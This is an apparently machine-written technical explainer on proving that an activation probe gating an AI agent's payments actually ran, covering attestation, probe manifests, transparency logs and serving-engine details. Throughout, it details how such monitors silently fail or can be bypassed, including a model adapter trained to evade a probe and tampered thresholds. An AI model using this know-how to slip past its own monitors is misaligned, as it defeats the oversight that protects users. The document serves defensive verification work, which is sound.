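# Proving that a required activation probe ran before an AI action was released

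## What has to be proved about an activation probe

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. It returns a score for some property of that text, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers use probes to monitor models in service, including Google's Gemini, mainly because a probe takes almost no computation to run.

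Many language models now work as agents, whose output can trigger a tool such as a database query or a bank transfer. The organisation that runs the serving system, the operator, can allow the tool to run only after the probe has returned a passing score. A customer whose money is transferred sees the transfer and perhaps a log line reading "probe passed". It is much harder for the customer to establish that the probe ran, that it was the agreed probe, or that its score affected this transfer. Methods for establishing these things use cryptography and the security hardware in recent processors.

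### From activations to a verdict

A language model splits text into tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token, an ordered list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed so far about that token in its context. This vector is the token's activation at that layer.

The example from here on is an invented small manufacturer that uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent runs on a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and each activation has 4,096 components. The operator has attached a probe at layer 16 to catch misuse of the payment tool, such as a transfer prompted by instructions that a fraudster hid in an email. An invoice arrives by email, and the model writes a tool call to pay 4,800 euros to the account printed on the invoice. The probe's input is the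 activation vector h at the last token of the proposed call.

The probe in the example is linear, the simplest kind, which Kramár and colleagues trace to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. It consists of a vector of weights w, also 4,096 numbers long, and one further number b, the bias. The score is

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and w·h measures how far h lies along it. To find the direction, developers run the model on labelled texts, save the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores separate the bad cases from the ordinary ones. They choose the layer largely by trial. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, picked layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by testing candidates on held-out data, and Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle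 of their model. There is no reason to expect weights fitted at one layer to give the right scores at another.

A payment is blocked if its score is above a threshold, τ, and passes otherwise. If w·h is 1.9, b is −3.1 and τ is 0, then s is −1.2 and the payment passes. Both research groups first put the score through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid preserves order, so a threshold of 0 on the raw score gives the same verdict as a threshold of 0.5 on the sigmoid's output. Mixing the two scales can change the verdict. A raw score of 0.3 becomes 0.57 after the sigmoid, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks the payment, but the payment would pass if the raw score were compared with 0.5 by mistake.

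The model has to compute h anyway, so the probe adds only some four thousand multiplications to a computation that takes billions. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes take about six orders of magnitude less computation than language-model monitors of similar accuracy. Anyone who has the text can rerun a filter that reads text, but rerunning a probe requires the activations, which stay inside the serving system unless the operator shares the model's weights. At two bytes a number, the probe fills only about 8 kilobytes, and changing one of those numbers, b, from −3.1 to −100 would let practically every payment pass while the probe went on running as before.

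### Why the operator's word may not be enough

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* that someone who uses an agent over the internet cannot see whether its advertised guardrail is running. A guardrail here is any check that restricts the agent's replies or tool calls. The user cannot tell if a negligent developer has misconfigured it, or if a dishonest one has skipped it or substituted a weakened copy. Opening the whole agent to inspection would help, but developers treat their prompts and code as trade secrets.

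Outside review is less useful when the reviewers work from the operator's own documents. They can judge whether the operator's account of its safeguards is consistent, but they have not observed a monitor or probe running. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, meaning model behaviour that the developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. They did not have the level of access that Anthropic later described in an announcement about independent evaluators. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

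An honest operator can also be wrong about its own system. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the affected traffic later without going back to the raw transcripts. In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, Anthropic published a risk report that did not consider these platforms. A later search of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, if the company had sincerely stated during those eleven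 months that its filters were in place, the statement would have been false for these platforms, and the company would not have known.

### Hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. It is designed to make finding two files with the same hash infeasible. Changing b from −3.1 to −100 gives the probe file an entirely different hash, so anyone who holds the hash of the approved probe can check whether another copy is identical. If the operator publishes the hash in advance, as a commitment, this also stops the operator from choosing a more convenient probe afterwards.

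A digital signature shows who issued a statement and that nobody has altered it since. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Signing the log line "probe passed" would stop a third party from forging or editing it undetected, but would not prove that it is true, because an operator who holds the key can sign the line without running the probe.

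Old evidence can be reused, because a genuine signed pass for a 40-euro payment on Monday still has a valid signature on Friday. To prevent this, the relying party (whoever acts on the evidence) sends a nonce, a fresh random value, with each request and accepts only evidence that includes it.

The signed statement is credible only if the probe and the signing key are kept where the operator cannot reach them. The usual candidate is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated region whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a common design. The processor encrypts memory with a key that it generates and keeps in protected registers, and the hypervisor, the software that manages the host's virtual machines, handles only the encrypted form. A confidential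 virtual machine is a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, that runs inside such a region. An administrator could still switch off the payment agent's machine, but should not be able to change the score.

An outsider then needs to learn what software is inside. As software loads, the hardware hashes it and stores the result, called a measurement, in a tamper-evident register. An attestation report (Intel calls it a quote) combines the measurement with data supplied by the caller, and the hardware signs the report with a key whose certificates lead back to the hardware maker. The caller's data ties the report to a particular event. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, this data is d = Hash(x, r), where x is the user's input and r is the agent's response. The user checks that the signature leads back to the maker, that the measurement equals the one computed from the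 published guardrail code, and that d matches the x and r in hand. When Jin and colleagues altered a line of the guardrail, the checks failed in all 10 trials. The checks also failed in all 100 trials with an altered report and all 100 with an altered response.

It is safer to treat a TEE's attestation report as proof only that the TEE started in a specific state, as Gloria Z describes it, because everything after the start depends on how the measured code behaves. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, defines TEE attestation of inference (the running of a trained model) more broadly, to cover the initial state, the code and the integrity of the computation. Jin and colleagues load the developer's private agent after the measurement, and they warn that the measured program must give the agent no way to run commands inside the TEE, since it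 could then bypass the guardrail. Many commercial services do not yet face this question. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference, which is inference inside a TEE.

### The seven claims inside "the probe ran"

The statement "the probe ran" combines seven claims about the 4,800-euro payment. Different evidence supports each claim, and a system can satisfy most of them but still fail one.

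1. The operator specified the right probe. Before the payment it signed a probe manifest, a list of everything that determines the verdict: the model, the probe, layer 16, the token position, the scaling, the threshold and the code. If the manifest names a probe with b = −100, every later step can be faultless and the check is still worthless.

2. The serving system loaded that probe unaltered. The 4,097 numbers in memory are the ones whose hash is in the manifest. The same goes for the model, because weights fitted to one version of a model may give poor scores on the next.

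3. The probe read the activations behind this output. The vector h came from layer 16, at the last token of this tool call, in the run of the model that produced the call. A system that fed the probe activations from some harmless invoice would get a genuine pass.

4. The system computed the verdict correctly. The score equals w·h + b for that h, and the comparison used the threshold on the right scale.

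5. The verdict belongs to this action. A pass for 4,800 euros to one account cannot serve for 48,000 euros to another, nor for the same payment a second time.

6. The action waited for the verdict. A release gate, the component that lets a tool call take effect only if its conditions are met, held the payment until a valid pass arrived. If the probe finishes a fifth of a second after the bank has accepted the transfer, it ran, and it prevented nothing.

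7. No action took another route. Every payment that the agent could make went through the gate, including retries, test accounts, maintenance scripts and any second copy of the service that somebody started and forgot.

Published designs already meet some of these requirements in part. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a monitor model examines an output for leaks of sensitive data, and the system signs a hash that covers the monitor, the attested output and the verdict. Claim 5 needs the same kind of record, with the payment in place of the output. Because the monitor works on the output itself, the design does not need to address claim 3, the origin of the activations. *KNOX* (2026) describes a hardware-assisted sandbox for checking generative models against rules. Its reference monitor evaluates every rule that applies to a proposed action and emits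 ALLOW or BLOCK, and the tool executes only on ALLOW. The signed record covers the action, the expected tool call, the rules and the verdict, which makes it a close match for claim 6.

Claim 7 is difficult to prove because it concerns something that did not happen. A thousand valid records for a thousand payments do not rule out another payment with no record. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one flag stopped both the classifiers and the logs. If the company had been signing verdicts on all its other routes, every signature would still have verified throughout those eleven months. Evidence for this claim has to come from a source that the bypass does not disable. In the payment example, that could be the bank's own list of transfers, which an auditor can match one by one against the verdict records.

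All seven claims can hold for a fraudulent payment. When McKenzie and colleagues set their best probe to raise false alarms on 1% of low-stakes interactions, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor they tested. A payment probe with the same hit rate would let through 57 of every 100 bad payments, each with a pass verdict and valid evidence that the probe ran. Jin and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, caught 54% of unsafe content in their test, and they state that nobody should advertise proof of a guardrail's execution as proof of safety. They add that a malicious developer can practise evading a public guardrail. In *KNOX*, where a model judges whether an action complies with a regulation, the attestation establishes which model was used, its input and its output, but whether the judgment is correct remains an empirical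 question. Testing has to establish how good a probe is, and the seven claims then allow somebody to apply the test results to a particular payment.

### Who trusts whom, and for what

The relying party in the example is mainly the manufacturer, whose money is at stake, but its bank or an outside auditor could also be one. The release gate could be one too, since it acts on the evidence each time it lets a payment through.

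The relying party depends on the operator to keep the service running, because no attestation can force a company to leave a machine switched on. But it should not have to take the operator's word on the seven claims. This need not imply suspicion of the operator, which may itself want the proof as protection against insiders. Insiders are people or AI agents with legitimate access to the serving system, such as an engineer who can set a configuration flag or a coding agent that can deploy software. They can also do damage by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions controls, still in development, that are meant to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than the company's standard ones. The relying party does not trust insiders for anything, and an operator that takes the threat seriously will limit how far it relies on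 any one of them.

The relying party now mostly has to trust the hardware maker, such as Intel or AMD for the processor and Nvidia for the graphics chips that do most of the model's arithmetic. It trusts the maker to have built isolation that works, to measure software correctly and to keep the signing keys secret. That is a lot to ask, given that researchers have published successful attacks on TEEs, and Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem. A cloud provider can also fill this role. Jin and colleagues ran their experiments on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and trusted Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code and protect the keys. This is sensible for a small developer who rents machines from Amazon. But if Amazon operated the agent, the evidence would come from the company whose conduct is in question, and the relying party would again have to take the operator's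 word.

The relying party still has to send a fresh nonce, follow the certificates back to the maker, and compare the measurement with an expected value. Establishing the expected value takes the most work. Gloria Z points out that the user of such a service did not write its code, and can know that the code runs unaltered without knowing what it does. Somebody has to read and test the code, then link their judgement to a hash. For the payment agent, the manufacturer or its auditor needs to know before the first invoice arrives which model, which 4,097 numbers and which threshold to expect.

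## Fixing in advance which probe, model and settings count

The operator of the payment agent can set these expectations by signing a probe manifest before the agent goes into service. The most obvious entry is a hash of the probe file, which proves little on its own because the same file can give very different verdicts with a different model or different settings.

### The same probe on a different model

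Operators often replace a model, usually with a version that has had more training. To test how this affects probes, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four models and applied them unchanged to successors, including versions that DeepSeek had trained further on text from a stronger reasoning model. The probes still ranked prompts well. Their AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, changed by no more than 0.011 on the DeepSeek versions in the main test. But a gate also needs a threshold, and the results at a fixed threshold changed more. With the threshold at 0, the share of benign but dangerous-sounding prompts that the probes flagged was 29% to 42% on the original models and 38% to 68% on the DeepSeek versions. Checking the hash of each probe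 file would not reveal this change, because the files stayed the same.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a threshold set to raise false alarms on 5% of benign inputs. Model updates preserved the ranking of inputs, but the false-alarm rate drifted from 5%. Someone can also train a model to evade a probe. The paper cites an experiment in which a model with a small adapter (extra weights added to the main ones) learned to shift its activations along the direction the probe reads, and the probe caught fewer bad cases. Adapters usually come in a separate file, so the hashes of the probe and the main weights would still match.

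The evidence on quantisation, which means storing a model's weights in fewer bits, is more mixed. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured a drift of at most 4.4% in an activation-based safety score, with the largest drift at 4 bits. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) found that a quantised model can match the original's overall accuracy while individual answers change, some for the better and some for the worse. Even if the average drift is small, quantisation could move the manufacturer's payment across the threshold if its score is close. It is safer to treat the quantised model as a different model, with its own hash and test results.

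### The fields of the manifest

A manifest for the payment agent could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and adapters | Hash of the weights and of every active adapter | A retrained model gives different scores and the threshold no longer fits |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Hash of each file | The same text reaches the model as different tokens |
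| Probe weights and bias | Hash of the 4,097 numbers | Somebody changes b to −100 |
| Layer and read point | Output of the 16th layer, counting from 1, before any normalisation | The probe reads a neighbouring layer or a rescaled vector |
| Token positions and pooling | Last token of the proposed call, no averaging | Averaging over many tokens hides the one that matters |
| Input scaling | None (folded into weights and bias) | A changed scaling file shifts every score |
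| Number format | bfloat16, with processor type and library versions | Scores near the threshold change, or overflow |
| Threshold | Pass only if the raw score is at most 0 | A moved threshold lets bad payments through |
| Gate code | Hash of the built program | A correct score leads to the wrong decision |
| Version and expiry date | Version 7, valid to 31 March | A probe with a known weakness stays acceptable |

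The entry for the read point is long because "layer 16" is ambiguous. Some programmers count layers from 0 and others from 1. Tsatsos counts from 0 and would call the output of the 16th layer "layer 15". Hugging Face's Transformers library returns a list in which entry 0 is the input to the first layer, so the same output is entry 16. In the library's code for Llama and Qwen models, only the last entry in the list has gone through a final normalisation. Tsatsos confirmed this in one version of the library, but the experiments were run without fixing a version. The manifest should specify one.

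Token positions matter for a similar reason. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes carried over from a base model to its finished version with little loss at the positions of the text being judged, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. Testing a probe at one position therefore does not show that it works at another. The chat template, the fixed formatting that marks who is speaking, can change which token the probe reads even if the probe is unchanged. If a new template adds a marker to the end of each tool call, a probe set to read "the last token" will read that marker instead. Tsatsos fed the models raw text with no template, so those results may not carry over to a service that uses one.

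Input scaling is easy to forget. Many probes, including those of Tsatsos, first standardise each component of the activation by subtracting its mean μᵢ over the training texts and dividing by its standard deviation σᵢ. The score is then

s = Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ + b = Σ (wᵢ/σᵢ)hᵢ + (b − Σ wᵢμᵢ/σᵢ)

On the right-hand side, the means are part of the bias. If they are stored in a separate file instead, anyone who can edit that file can lower every score by the same amount, as if they had changed b, without changing the hash of w and b. The operator can hash the means and standard deviations too, or fold them into the weights and bias as in the example, which leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding.

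The hardware's rounding depends on the number format and the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied both and compared the verdicts of the same probes. Between runs, 0.076% of verdicts changed at the end of the prompt. At the 20th generated token, 2.8% changed, mostly because rounding had led the model to write different text. Where the text matched, about 0.15% changed. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varied, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed. The probes were tested on easy tasks such as spam detection, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because more of their cases lie near the threshold.

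In one combination, Gemma-3-4B in float16, the activations exceeded the largest number the format can hold and became NaN ("not a number"). In standard floating-point arithmetic, NaN is not greater than, less than or equal to anything. A gate written to block when s > 0 would therefore pass every payment, and one written to pass only when s ≤ 0 would block every payment. The two rules give the same result for ordinary numbers but not for NaN, so the manifest has to state the rule and cover the code.

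A threshold is also hard to interpret without the data used to set it. Thresholds that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. An auditor will want the threshold recorded with the hash of the test set and the hit rate and false-alarm rate that the operator measured on that set.

### When to take the hash

Hashing the 8-kilobyte probe is almost instant, but the model's weights, at 16 bits each, take up about 16 gigabytes. A processor core with special instructions for SHA-256 can realistically hash 1.5 gigabytes a second, so hashing the weights takes about eleven seconds. That is acceptable at start-up but far too slow to repeat for every payment. The system therefore hashes the weights once, as it loads them, and the hash matches the weights in use only if nothing has changed them since.

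Quantisation is the most likely such change. Suppose the loader reads the 16 gigabytes of weights, hashes them and then converts them to 4 bits, which leaves about 4 gigabytes. The hash matches the manifest, but the loader never hashes the 4-bit model that processes payments, so whoever controls the conversion settings can alter that model without changing the hash. Gloria Z warns that a check made too early in loading may miss relevant properties of the model in this way. The simplest remedy is to quantise once in advance, test the probe on the result, and put the hash of the quantised file in the manifest. If the loader has to do the conversion instead, the manifest also needs the hash of the converted weights.

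The loader should also copy each file into protected memory and hash that copy. If it hashes the file on disk and then reads it again, whoever controls the disk can swap the file in between.

### Measurement completeness

A measurement is complete if it covers every component that influences the model's behaviour in service. Gloria Z includes feature flags, the arguments of the start command and environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing shows how hard this is. The service runs a language model inside confidential virtual machines to summarise users' messages without Meta being able to read them. The security firm Trail of Bits examined it before launch, with full access to the source code. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists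 the 28 issues found, eight of them of high severity.

The host gave each virtual machine a disk of settings that the measurement did not cover. One file on the disk set environment variables for a program with full privileges. An engineer with access to the host could have added LD_PRELOAD, a variable that makes Linux load a chosen library before a program's own code, and pointed it at malicious software disguised as a data file. Attestation would still have succeeded. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables and limits their values to 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes.

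This fix keeps foreign code out but would not be enough for a probe. If the payment agent took its threshold from one of the permitted variables, the value 1000 would satisfy those rules and let almost every payment pass. A setting that affects the verdict has to be in the manifest or in the measured code.

The measurement also did not cover the ACPI tables, through which a host describes its hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain small programs, and Hess and colleagues showed that one could write a chosen value to a chosen address in the protected machine's memory without changing the measurement. Overwriting b takes two bytes. Meta added a boot program that compares the tables with a hash included in the measurement.

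Two other findings concern data files, and a probe is a data file. Meta hashed each file in a folder, sorted the hashes by file name and hashed the resulting list, but left out the names. The auditors describe a folder with one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones. Somebody could rename the files so that the system used the wrong prompt for long conversations, without changing the folder's hash. A folder with a strict probe and a lenient one would have the same weakness. The auditors recommend packing the folder into an archive that preserves names and hashing the archive. Meta left this issue open and replied that such files cannot run unmeasured code. That reply would not resolve the problem for probes, because a probe's numbers determine the verdict without running any code.

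The auditors also found that when they altered a file so that it no longer matched its published hash, the checking program reported an error but the main service started anyway. Meta has since fixed this.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives a rule for all these cases, which is to measure everything the system loads or treat it as hostile. For the payment agent, an engineer can trace every file, variable and network reply that the system reads between start-up and the release of a payment. Each one goes into the manifest unless the engineer can show that it does not affect the verdict. The engineer can then alter the items one at a time and confirm that the system refuses to start. If it still starts, the check on that item is not being enforced.

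### Linking the hashes to source code and training data

The manufacturer's auditor reads the gate's source code, but the manifest contains the hash of a compiled program. A reproducible build lets the auditor check that the hash matches the source. The operator publishes the source and the exact version of every tool and library used to compile it, so anyone who compiles it with those versions gets a bit-for-bit identical program, with the same hash.

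Meta could not offer this for WhatsApp because somebody had compiled the boot program by hand, and the build fetched it from internal storage. Hess and colleagues sketch how one engineer could have substituted a boot program that compares only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. Finding a malicious file that matches 4 bytes takes about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer, while matching all 32 would take about 2²⁵⁶. The altered boot program would behave normally in every test, and its measurement would go into the public log with Meta's approval. Meta now builds its software automatically from recorded sources, but outsiders still could not reproduce the full images when the audit closed.

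When a build cannot be fully reproduced, a build service outside the developer's control can sign a statement of which source produced which program. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes extending such statements to models and their training, using two existing tools. In-toto is a standard format for signed statements about how a file was made, and it identifies the file by its hash. Sigstore signs such statements with short-lived certificates tied to the signer's identity. The statements would cover the training data, scripts, library versions, random seeds and hardware, and a gate would use them to decide whether to admit, quarantine or block each file. Tan and colleagues have not yet reported tests of the gate.

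This kind of record could be unusually strong for a probe, because training one takes so little compute that it can be repeated. Khatri retrained several hundred probes from the same saved activations with the same random seed, and every accuracy figure came out identical. An auditor with the activations, the code and the seed could probably rebuild the payment probe and compare it with the record, although nobody can do this in practice for the underlying model.

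### Publishing manifests in a log

An operator can sign two manifests, show the auditor the strict one and run the lenient one. An append-only transparency log makes this detectable. The operator has to enter every manifest in a public list from which nobody can remove an entry undetected, and the relying party rejects any manifest that comes without proof that it is on the list.

Such logs are usually Merkle trees. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single root hash remains. To prove that a manifest is among a million entries, the log supplies the 20 neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root, 640 bytes in all. A similar proof shows that today's tree only adds entries to yesterday's. Sigstore's log, Rekor, works this way.

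WhatsApp's log, which the internet company Cloudflare maintains, covers more than programs. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), from a second audit of the same service, mentions hashes of the language model's prompts among the entries. Meta also logs hashes of the model weights and shows the weights only to reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. An operator could likewise log a probe's hash and show the probe only to such reviewers, so that attackers cannot use a published copy to practise evading it.

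Hess and colleagues found two weaknesses in this log that a log of manifests should avoid. First, WhatsApp's app did not check which of Meta's logs a proof came from, so it would have accepted an entry from a test log that nobody monitored. Meta fixed this. Second, Cloudflare signed each state of the log without including the hash of the previous state, so Cloudflare and Meta together could have shown different histories to different people. Meta did not fix the second weakness, on the grounds that both companies would have to cheat.

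A log also helps only if somebody reads it. The audit judged WhatsApp by a standard of eventual transparency, under which malicious code may run for a while as long as someone is likely to discover it later. The manufacturer's money may be gone by then, so it can have the gate accept only manifests that its own auditor has countersigned, or that have been in the log for a week.

### Replacing a probe

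Any change to any field requires a new manifest, so a model update needs one even if the probe stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* recommends testing the probe again at its actual threshold after every update. The shortcut of choosing a new threshold that reproduces the old decisions on benign inputs restored the false-alarm rate only when those inputs came from the same population as the original validation data.

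Retraining the probe also shifts its scores. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco for security detectors in general. It converts each new version's scores to a scale on which a given score always corresponds to the same false-alarm rate. In one test, the actual rate stayed within a relative 2.3% of the target for targets from 10% down to 0.1%. The conversion data take up less than 200 kilobytes. They would affect a payment's verdict as much as the probe does, so their hash would belong in the manifest.

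The system must also reject old manifests. WhatsApp's app at first accepted log proofs of any age, so a malicious engineer could have brought back an old software image with a known vulnerability. The proofs now expire after three weeks, and Hess and colleagues also advised building a minimum version number into the app.

Three weeks of validity lets a company update its servers gradually, with old and new versions running side by side. With a probe, that overlap also lets an insider send a bad payment to whichever version passes it. If each version catches 43% of bad payments, as assumed earlier, and their errors are independent, both will catch only 18% (0.43²), so 82 bad payments in 100 could get through instead of 57. Two versions of one probe will mostly agree, so the real figure would be closer to 57, but it could not be lower.

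To avoid it, the release gate can store the hash of exactly one current manifest and accept only verdicts that refer to it. The operator publishes version 8 and its start time some days ahead so that the auditor can test it. If the model is unchanged, the new probe can run alongside the old one during this period for comparison, but the gate ignores its verdicts. At the start time, the gate stops releasing payments, replaces the stored hash of version 7 with that of version 8 in a single step, and resumes. A payment that passed under version 7 but has not yet been released needs a new verdict. The gate never accepts a version number lower than the current one, so if version 8 has problems, the operator has to republish the old probe as version 9, which leaves a public record.

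If there are several gates and each one's clock may be wrong by up to one second, version 7 has to end at least two seconds before version 8 begins. Otherwise, a gate with a slow clock could still accept the old manifest while a gate with a fast clock already accepts the new one. No payment can pass during those two seconds, but a supplier waiting for 4,800 euros is unlikely to notice the delay.

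## Making sure the probe reads the activations behind the output

The manifest can require the probe to read layer 16 at the last token of the tool call, but the serving engine, the program that runs the model for many users at once, determines which activations exist and where they are in memory. To save time, engines skip some computation, record and replay some of it, and process requests from different users together. These shortcuts barely change the model's text, so they are hard to notice from outside. Even if the operator loads the probe correctly, it can receive only a fraction of the activations it needs, or activations from another customer's request.

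### The path of a request

vLLM and SGLang are two open-source engines that handle a request in broadly the same way. For the 4,800-euro invoice, the agent software sends a prompt containing its instructions, the tool descriptions, the earlier messages and the new email. The engine turns the prompt into tokens, and a scheduler puts them into a batch with tokens from other requests. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) divides the computation that follows into prefill, in which the model processes the prompt tokens in parallel, and decode, in which it generates the output one token at a time. In both phases the engine stores each token's keys and values, vectors through which later tokens take account of it, in a KV cache. Once the tool call is complete, the engine returns its text and the release gate needs a verdict.

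The simplest way to attach a probe is a software hook, a Python function that runs each time a chosen part of the model finishes. But hooks are slow. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) put hooks at seven points in every layer and measured a slowdown of 34% to 60%.

Their own library, DMI-Lib, instead compiles a copying operation into the model. The operation writes the activations to a buffer on the graphics chip (GPU), and a separate thread moves them to main memory. Copying from the same seven points per layer added 0.4% to 6.8% overhead. Copying the layer outputs of a small Qwen model left its output bit-for-bit identical. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also uses read-only hooks in a serving engine to record data for a later proof.

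The engine can also send a copy of the activations to another process, where the probe runs. vLLM has a built-in feature for this, and Schmitt-Ulms calculates in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that four layers' activations for about 8,000 tokens take 268 megabytes. By default, the feature saves activations only for prompt tokens, according to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, but the payment probe reads the last token of the tool call, which is an output token. Unless the request sets the include_output_tokens option, a program that takes the last row of the saved file would score the end of the prompt instead.

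Even with that option on, the last token may have no activation. The model computes a token's activation when it takes the token as input, one step after generating it. If the engine stops as soon as the closing bracket of the tool call appears, the model never takes the bracket as input. The operator must then either let the model run one more step or name an earlier token in the manifest.

### Prompt tokens that come from the cache

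An agent repeatedly sends nearly the same prompt, with a little more at the end each time. Engines use prefix caching to reuse the stored keys and values for any opening part of the prompt they have already processed. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that the scheduler divides the prompt into blocks and looks up each block by a hash of its own tokens and everything before them. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) explains that SGLang instead searches a tree of token sequences for the longest match.

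The model does not run on the matched tokens, so a hook or compiled operation has no layer-16 output to read for them. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) cites a study of roughly 4,300 coding-agent sessions in which the median call had about 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones. A probe meant for the whole prompt but attached only to new computation would read 0.7% of the tokens in such a call.

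Caching harms probes that combine scores from many tokens, but not a probe that reads only the last prompt token. The engine still has to process that token to predict the first word of the output, and the token's activation reflects the cached text through the stored keys and values.

Turning the cache off for calls that need a verdict solves the problem but gives up most of the saving. Another solution is to cache the activations too. Schmitt-Ulms explains that vLLM's extraction feature keeps them in the same kind of memory as the keys and values, so prefix caching still works. LMCache's *Hidden states* describes a separate store that returns activations only for the longest prefix that has both activations and keys and values stored. It deletes the activations when the keys and values are deleted. Storing the activations takes 8 kilobytes per token for the payment model.

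Storing the probe's running result takes much less space. The contents of that result depend on how the probe combines tokens. The table below lists some of the rules that Kramár and colleagues compare, and its right-hand column follows from their formulas.

| Rule for combining tokens | What to store with each cached block |
|---|---|
| Mean of the token scores | Sum of the scores so far, number of tokens |
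| Maximum score | Highest score so far |
| Maximum of an exponential moving average | Current average, highest average so far |
| Attention: a weighted mean whose weights depend on the activations | For each set of weights, the weighted sum and the sum of the weights |
| Highest weighted mean in any window of 10 tokens | Scores and weights of the last 9 tokens, highest mean so far |

The stored result's label also needs to include the hash of the probe manifest. Otherwise, after a switch from version 7 to version 8, the system would combine the old probe's scores for the cached tokens with the new probe's scores for the rest. vLLM already lets a request include a "cache salt", a string that goes into the hash of the first block, so that only requests with the same salt share cached blocks. It is meant to stop one customer from inferring another's prompts from response times. An operator could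 add the manifest's hash to each customer's salt. Each new manifest would then start with an empty cache, which is safe but temporarily slower.

### Recorded graphs that skip Python

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the engine can replay without Python launching each one. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) states that ordinary Python does not run inside a replayed graph. According to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, vLLM by default replays one graph for the entire model at each decode step. A Python hook on layer 16 would therefore not run while the model writes the payment. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a plug-in for reading and changing activations, confirms that such hooks run only in eager mode, where Python launches every operation.

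The failure is easy to miss because the hook can still run some of the time. The engine runs the model's Python code at start-up to record the graphs, so the hook probably runs then and leaves a log entry that makes it look active. vLLM also falls back to eager mode when no recorded graph fits the current batch, so an engineer who tests the hook with an unusual batch could see it work even though it is inactive in ordinary traffic.

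Running everything in eager mode fixes this but is slower. LMSYS found that prefill on one large model was 1.93 times as fast with full graphs as in eager mode. SGLang also lets a developer mark a function to run in ordinary Python between two recorded segments, and prefill was still 1.70 times as fast as in eager mode. The plug-in by Ko and colleagues now builds the copying step into the graph by default, as DMI-Lib does.

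A compiled-in probe may score the previous request's activations by mistake. The compiled graph reads and writes at fixed memory addresses, so if a copy fails, the old activations may still be in the buffer. To prevent this, the system can fill the buffer with NaN before each step. If the copy then fails, the score will be NaN, and the manifest's threshold rule will block the payment.

### Batches, multiple GPUs and draft tokens

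In a batch, the activations of several requests form one long table, and the engine has to assign each row to the right request. In 2025, a user of SGLang 0.4.4, fuvty, in *[Bug] Hidden states is not correctly acquired for batched processing*, sent four prompts together and expected one new row for each, but the first request got one row, the second got three, and the other two got none. Dutch-voyage (2025), in *[FIX] fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect*, traced the error to prefix caching. The table contained rows only for newly computed tokens, but the code gave each request as many rows as its whole prompt had tokens.

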